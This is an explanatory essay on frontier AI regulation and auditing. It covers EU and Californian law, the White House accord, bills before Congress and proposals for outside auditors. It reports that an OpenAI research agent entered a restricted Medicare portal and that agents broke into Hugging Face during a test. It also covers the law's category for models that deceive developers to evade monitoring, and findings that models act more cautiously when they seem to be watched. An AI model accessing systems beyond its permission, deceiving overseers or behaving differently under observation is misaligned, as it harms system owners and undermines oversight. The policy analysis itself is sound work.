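Technical standards are meant to spell out what vague words like "appropriate" require. European standards bodies write them, and the Commission can give them a special legal status. If a provider follows such a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard on accuracy, for example, could specify which tests the vendor should run and how to report the results. The vendor may use another method, but then it must itself show that the method is good enough.

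Standards also affect who checks a product. A provider of face-recognition software can assess its own product if it follows a harmonised standard, but must go to an outside assessor, called a notified body, if no standard exists. A provider of hiring software does not face this outside check when standards are missing, and has to interpret the law alone.

The requirements for listed uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says this was mainly because the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were late. It concludes that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

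Digital-rights groups opposed the delay because it leaves people without the promised protection for longer. If a hiring system wrongly rejects someone in 2027, that person will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws, which have few rules on how to test software. The delay matters less for the hospital's patients, since the assistant would still need approval as a medical device.

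There were real reasons for the delay, since it is hard to certify a product before certification bodies and standards exist. But the EU's institutions and member states were responsible for putting much of this in place, and companies that prepared on time gained nothing by it. The legislators could also have kept the original dates for duties that don't depend on standards, such as keeping logs. In the amendment, the legislators ask the Commission to make sure that the supporting measures are ready next time, but the new dates apply whether or not they are.

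The amendment also clarifies a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This makes sense for a hospital scanner with a fixed design, but it also rewards vendors that rush a product out before the deadline and then avoid improving it. Assistants built on general-purpose models will probably lose the exemption sooner, because their developers often replace the models.

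Some of the amendment's changes are permanent. Legislators moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028. They also made clear that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure could endanger someone. But they added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on apps that create fake nude pictures of real people without consent.

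### Duties for the makers of general-purpose models

Product-safety law regulates products according to their intended use, so it fits general-purpose models badly. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for them, which has applied since August 2025. Their developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. They must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The hospital's vendor needs this information for its own risk management, though it doesn't replace examining the model.

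Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the developer must assess and reduce these risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

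A code of practice describes how to do this. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to send the AI Office a report on each new model that explains why its risks are acceptable. This report is similar to a safety case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer, but Meta refused.

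Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must still show in some other way that it meets the underlying duties. The code gives its signers less protection than a harmonised standard would, because authorities don't have to presume that a developer who follows it has obeyed the law. The AI Office has been able to enforce the chapter since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

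The AI Office also supervises most systems built by the same provider as the underlying model. A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model therefore has a single supervisor, while national authorities would supervise the hospital's vendor. This should reduce confusion over who checks what when one company makes both the model and the system.

### California's transparency law

California took a narrower approach. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take specific precautions against catastrophe. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). It mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk, rather than to take specific precautions.

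SB 53 covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have more duties. The California State Assembly's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law also counts serious injuries. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists some exclusions, including harm from information already public in much the same form.

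Every large frontier developer has to publish a framework and update it each year. According to another law firm, Fisher Phillips, the framework sets out the developer's risk thresholds, precautions, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. A developer that releases a new model also has to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

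A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The law therefore requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. This is one of the law's better features, since a model can escape its developer's control or attack other computers even if it has not been released.

Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

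- somebody tampers with or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the law's text on CounselStack, a legal database, the developer has to explain briefly what happened, why it qualifies as a reportable incident and whether it involved internal use. The state doesn't publish individual reports, but from 2027 its emergency office has to publish an anonymized yearly summary.

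Employees may notice problems that their company would rather not report. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they warn the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such warnings and keep the employee informed about their response. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem may get less protection.

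Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. The EU's rules for general-purpose models allow much larger fines, up to $300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. But California's penalties apply to large developers that break their own published frameworks as well as to those that don't publish one. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company puts it in its framework, although this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

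New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has adopted a framework inspired by California's.

If the hospital's assistant gave one patient fatal advice, none of SB 53's four categories would normally cover it, because nobody would have lost control of the model, but European rules on products would. Five years after its first draft, however, the EU delayed its rules, while California's law took effect about three months after Newsom signed it.

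### Whether to wait for evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. AI changes so fast that a law written too early may lock in rules that don't work. But if lawmakers wait until the dangers are well understood, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

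The AI Act illustrates the first danger. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and built it around systems with a stated purpose. Legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. As an example of the second danger, Singer and colleagues point out that some risks were hypothetical when SB 53 passed but are now well documented. Within a year, models had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

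SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It takes a "trust but verify" approach, which the expert group that Newsom convened first suggested. Companies, which have much of the expertise, choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check those claims.

This is a reasonable start, because transparency does little harm if the feared dangers never appear. If every developer has to publish its thresholds, outsiders can at least compare them and notice when one company weakens its own. But the law relies much more on trust than on verification, because it provides no inspectors to check the documents that companies give the state about themselves, and it lets companies decide whether to hire an outside auditor. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives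 enough information about serious incidents. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations it concerns, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the emergency office that receives the incident reports.

The approach also depends on what counts as an incident. If companies have to report only deaths, injuries and catastrophes, lawmakers will get their evidence after the harm they hoped to prevent. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason. SB 53 moves toward this with its category for deceptive models, but the category is narrow.

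### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on frontier AI. Its four layers are internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord is "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

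The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review its compliance.

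These dates make the promises easier to check, since by New Year's Day anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the accord leaves the most important questions open. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December and give it no useful information, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company sets its own standards, so one with low standards could comply fully. None of the dated commitments covers reporting incidents. Companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have made none of these commitments.

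*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is fair about enforcement but perhaps a little harsh, since a public promise gives employees, customers and journalists something to hold a company to, and the accord leaves room for Congress to turn it into law.

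### Proposals before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules, none of which had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three of the bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), from the magazine Reason, describes a fourth, more drastic bill.

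| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties |
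| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development |

The proposals handle the evidence dilemma differently. Schiff's bill would require the developer to satisfy the government before release, so doubt about a model's safety would count against releasing it. European medical-device law works on the same principle, but METR's reviews suggest it would be hard to apply to frontier models, because nobody yet has good measures of whether a model is misaligned. Sanders and Casar would not wait for such measures. The SAFE AI Act would produce evidence much faster than SB 53 because its evaluators could see for themselves what a company was doing. However, most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and frontier models change a great deal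 in that time.

### Would any of these rules have revealed the Medicare breach?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model had reached public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that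 the incident may have affected three other government systems.

Neither the EU's law nor California's protects Australians, but the breach is a good test of how each would apply to a similar case in its own jurisdiction.

| Rule | Deadline | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | Probably not, because a research agent is not a high-risk product |
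| EU duties for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice gives 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, unless the model was exempt as research |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| White House accord | None | No |

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance interprets these duties broadly. But they apply only to high-risk systems, so an agent with no medical or hiring purpose would not be covered if it strayed into a government database while doing research, however much damage it did.

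The rules for general-purpose models fit the case better, since they cover whatever the model does. A developer following the code would have had five days to report a serious breach. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI could have argued that its research model was exempt. A regulator could have replied that the model was no longer confined to research once it entered somebody else's computers, or that it was a version of a model already on sale. The law doesn't clearly settle who would be right.

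SB 53 covers internal use, but its definition of an incident is too narrow for a law meant to gather early evidence about dangerous models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law would probably have missed the agent's breach of a government's health system, which would have qualified only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

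Even a report might not have reached the people who needed to act on it. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but not to foreign governments, so Services Australia might not have been told of a breach that only OpenAI knew about. In the EU, the report would go first to the AI Office. If an agent broke into the hospital's records, the hospital would need to know quickly so that it could fix the security flaw and warn patients. European data-protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, but that period starts only when the organisation learns of the breach.

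Both laws also set the reporting deadline from the day the developer becomes aware of an incident, not the day it happens. A company that monitors its agents carefully therefore has to report sooner than one that rarely checks them. A rule that worked for the Medicare breach would need to cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt, apply to research models, require developers to monitor their agents, and make them tell the owner of the affected system within days. It would not prevent every delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too.

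## Who should check what developers claim?

Most of what regulators know about frontier developers comes from the developers, who write the risk reports that go to the EU's AI Office and the incident reports that go to California. A company that wants to look safe has reason to leave things out, and even an honest company can miss its own mistakes. Other industries deal with this by having outsiders examine a company's private records.

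Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how this could work for AI. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report that asked developers for verifiable claims. In a frontier AI audit, an outside body with access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims. It also judges the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, including the developer's own policies. Some co-authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, that could gain business or influence if such audits are adopted.

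### Why publication isn't enough

Brundage and colleagues want developers to publish more, but they think some facts should stay secret. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves, and details of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would help terrorists. Published test results are also hard to interpret, because readers usually can't tell exactly how a company ran a test or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Even with every detail, a hospital's managers, for example, would need an expert to explain what the results meant.

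Anthropic's August risk report shows how far a public account can differ from a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible. METR, which had read both, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but only readers of the private version could tell how close the speedup was to a factor of two.

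An audit of one product can also miss risks elsewhere in the company. A developer's public chatbot may be well guarded while a more capable research model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal ran on a research model, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would probably have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions.

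### Four levels of assurance

Some audits take three weeks and others could continue for years, so readers need to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Each level describes how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is terrible.

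| Assurance | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an online connection, with and without its filters; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model |
| Moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
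| High | Several years | Every model in full, any decision or process the auditor asks about, and continuous records of training and use | That the monitoring tools work and nobody has tampered with the hardware supply |
| Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that nobody can secretly alter, inspections at short notice, and the findings of several separate audit teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

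After a limited-assurance audit, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. With moderate assurance, the auditor could say they had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. High assurance is the first level at which an auditor could say that the company had no undisclosed large training runs. Very high assurance is meant for readers who expect the company to cheat, and draws on arms-control treaty verification. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

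In January 2026, only limited assurance was available. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first examples. They expected moderate assurance to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreeing on methods. With significant investment, they thought high assurance might be ready in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates. They recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

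They estimate that a limited-assurance audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more, though they call these figures very uncertain. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a company that can afford to train a frontier model, money is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy.

### How an auditor would check one claim

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model says that its weights are well protected. That is too vague to verify, which was Cotra's complaint about companies' claims. Using RAND's scale of security levels, the developer could instead claim that organised criminals could not copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues don't discuss this example, but their descriptions suggest what each kind of audit would establish.

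In a limited-assurance audit, the auditor reads the security policy, interviews the head of security, and receives a written statement that only 40 people can access the model weights. The auditor might notice that the policy doesn't mention a new data centre. If nothing looks wrong, the auditor can say that the developer has a sensible plan, but not that the developer follows it.

With moderate assurance, the auditor compares the plan with what people do. If the policy requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, the auditor might pick 50 copies at random and check the approvals. Even if all 50 are in order, the rule of three implies that up to about 6% of all copies could lack the required approvals, and a thief needs only one copy. The auditor could also hire penetration testers, who try to break in with the company's permission. If they get in, the claim is probably false,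 but the auditor learns less if they fail, because real criminals may have more time or skill. Neither check would reveal an employee who took the weights out of the building on a USB stick without recording the copy.

A high-assurance auditor would verify every important part of the security arrangements and keep monitoring them for years. They could find an old copy of the weights that researchers had left on a poorly protected computer, and would notice if somebody made another. With very high assurance, the auditor's conclusion should hold even if the developer was trying to hide a theft.

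These audits would not make model weights safer against a stronger attacker. An auditor could be almost certain that the weights are safe from criminals but vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. Developers already hire ordinary security auditors, whose methods are well established, but Brundage and colleagues say that outside checks of how companies protect their weights are much less developed.

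### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it to check that it was keeping its commitments, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work.

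Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave them equipment and a place to work, and they can use its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

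OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation examines an agreed subject and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, and because models change so quickly, a delay can matter as much as a redaction.

METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond limited assurance, because its staff can follow the work as it happens and question the people doing it. But verifying a slowdown would take at least high assurance. The evaluators would need a reliable account of everything Anthropic's computers were doing to show that it had no hidden training run. Nobody has yet shown that auditors can do this at a frontier company.

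Amodei said Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes two critics who don't find this reassuring. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consulting firm, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question".

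Chiodo's objection goes too far, because auditors need private access partly to see facts that shouldn't become public. Edwards's worry is harder to dismiss, since the company has a reason to redact too much and the power to do it. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disputes to an arbitrator and having the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair. METR has done something similar by commenting publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report were reasonable.

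### What accountants learned from Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after misleading investors about its finances for years. The scandal also destroyed Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved Enron's accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and it audited some work that it had helped to design.

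American accountants largely regulated themselves until 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

These reforms removed some of the worst conflicts of interest, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who were careless, or who completed every procedure but in a way that could miss the larger problem. Financial auditors also have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, although much of the public thinks an audit rules it out. An AI company's customers could make the same mistake if they saw the word "audited" and didn't ask what level of assurance the audit provided.

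The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of having no outside checks at all. The US regulator let Boeing employees certify 96% of the aircraft's parts on its behalf. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of these employees felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting a safety concern.

Frontier AI auditing in late 2026 looks more like accounting before the Enron scandal than after it. No official body inspects the auditors, and no general rule stops a firm from advising a developer on its safety controls and then assessing them. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, which gives it one advantage over Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. But it needs their permission for access, and an evaluator that fears losing access may soften a report, much as an accountant might to keep a fee.

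Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections used in finance. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, their pay would not depend on the result, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. An auditor would also avoid relying heavily on a single client. In finance, the threshold for concern is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Staying below that would be hard in such a small industry, since even an auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its fees from each.

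Somebody else could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, an industry levy, a fund controlled by a regulator, and businesses that use the models. Insurers look promising because they want to know the true risk of accidents they would have to pay for. However, some have begun to exclude harm from AI from their policies, which removes their reason to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which arrangement works best, so they called for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026.

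### A small field whose members know each other

Critics also worry about friendships and shared beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Others have attacked people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into preventing AI catastrophes.

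Some of the ties are personal. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR. AI companies respond that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models.

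Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

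The charges of bias point in different directions, since someone who sees AI as a likely catastrophe might exaggerate the risk, while someone with friends at Anthropic might play it down. METR's reviews contain some evidence against both, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but also called the company's report far from adequate. Gyges is probably wrong that METR can't be a meaningful check at all, as it has already told the public things that Anthropic's own report did not. But he is right about METR's lack of authority, since Anthropic could dismiss METR over a report it disliked, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

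Working inside the company might strengthen these ties. Chiodo says auditors need access to people more than to documents, because nobody can get through a million documents without help. But he also expects that embedded auditors will make friends with staff at Friday drinks and then find it harder to criticise them. Edwards calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce this risk by regularly replacing the embedded auditors and having a second team that has never worked there review the evidence.

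That would take more people than the field has. According to Brundage and colleagues, probably only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, so the six now at Anthropic would have been more than a tenth of them. METR also works inside OpenAI, so one small nonprofit is an important check on two of the leading developers. Chiodo argues that every development role needs a counterpart on the audit team, because otherwise nobody can audit that part of the work.

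Brundage and colleagues suggest finding more people to check developers' claims by training academics and pairing large accounting or security firms with specialists. Someone who recently left a developer, or still owns its shares, could do a narrow technical job under another person's direction. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the report identifies them. Curi also mentions more adventurous ideas, such as Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models.

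### Models that change faster than audits

Evaluators often get only a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes only days. Brundage and colleagues say developers have changed models during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without warning when their computers were overloaded. Even after a perfect audit, a developer can turn off a filter or give the model a new tool the next day.

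One proposal is for each audit report to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. The certificate would expire automatically if any of them changed. Auditors could review things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, examine each major release separately, and use software to monitor everyday changes. This is sensible, but there is no agreement on how big a change should count. If the threshold is too low, a hospital using the system will receive so many warnings that its staff ignore them.

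Models may also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026, Transluce reported giving frontier models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length and more critically. Some older models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

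A model may respond to embedded evaluators as if they were employees of an AI company, so the evaluators could see more careful behaviour than the hospital's patients do. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when nothing in its input suggests that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both deliberate tests, to look for dangers that haven't occurred yet, and samples of ordinary use, to check whether the tests were realistic.

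### Audit laws in three states

The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, as Stan reported. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct the audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who is qualified, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

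Three states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. (The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the Californian ones.)

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results |
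| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to bring people together to write standards for organisations that verify AI |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and recommend a law |

Only Illinois requires developers to have an audit. California is setting up a system for approving auditors, but SB 53, its main law on frontier models, doesn't require developers to hire one. The two approaches would work much better together, because a yearly audit achieves little if anyone can perform it, and a register of good auditors has no effect on developers who never hire one.

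Auditors also need standards to measure a company against. Brundage and colleagues note that existing rules contain few substantive standards and mostly require developers to have a safety policy, so a company with a weak policy could easily pass an audit. The EU's code of practice goes somewhat further on outside scrutiny, because developers who sign it agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators.

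### A standards body run by developers

The largest developers want to write the standards themselves, through a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

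*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce its decisions.

李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the organisers of the planned body had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think has too few resources. They didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at first. Some people in the industry fear that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially those with open models. Possible scientific advisers included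 METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, although the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The companies then went ahead on their own, without an important part of the FINRA model, which is supervision by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had warned in July that such a body's success would depend on design choices like these.

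A body run by developers could still be useful, because it could quickly produce a common format for incident reports and a minimum standard for tests, and the companies know more about their models than any government does. But if it also certified auditors, developers would be deciding who was allowed to inspect them, and an auditor who embarrassed one of the body's founders might worry about losing its certificate. If METR's founder also joined the body, its critics could point to one more tie.

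### The eight recommendations

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work, because governments struggle to pay AI experts enough or to keep up with the technology. But they want public authorities to oversee the auditors. They make eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Pay for public analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are | Outsiders can't compare audits |
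| Create a nonprofit overseer of auditors like the PCAOB, with standards that government approves | Bad auditors face no penalty |
| Accredit auditors, with extra certificates for specialists | Buyers can't tell who is qualified |
| Protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith from lawsuits and account bans | Some will avoid the riskiest systems or keep quiet |
| Settle which insurance policies cover harm from AI | Insurers have little reason to demand audits |
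| Require audits when governments buy AI, especially for health and defence | Too few customers ask for them |
| Fund research on high and very high assurance | Auditors can't yet rule out deception |
| Try out those methods at the leading companies | Nobody knows which of them work in practice |

The overseer matters most because it would provide the independent oversight that auditors lacked before Enron. To keep it independent, Brundage and colleagues propose diverse funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and perhaps giving several governments the power to appoint and remove board members. The authority that developers plan to set up would do some of the same work, but without government approval. A law could add that approval later, as Congress did for accounting, but it would be better to pass one before a scandal.

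Auditors need legal protection, with limits. An auditor usually has much less money than a developer, and a lawsuit over a critical report could ruin the auditor. But with complete protection, a careless auditor could approve a dangerous model and face no consequences. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow recognised good practice, and warn against rules that leave nobody liable for harm.

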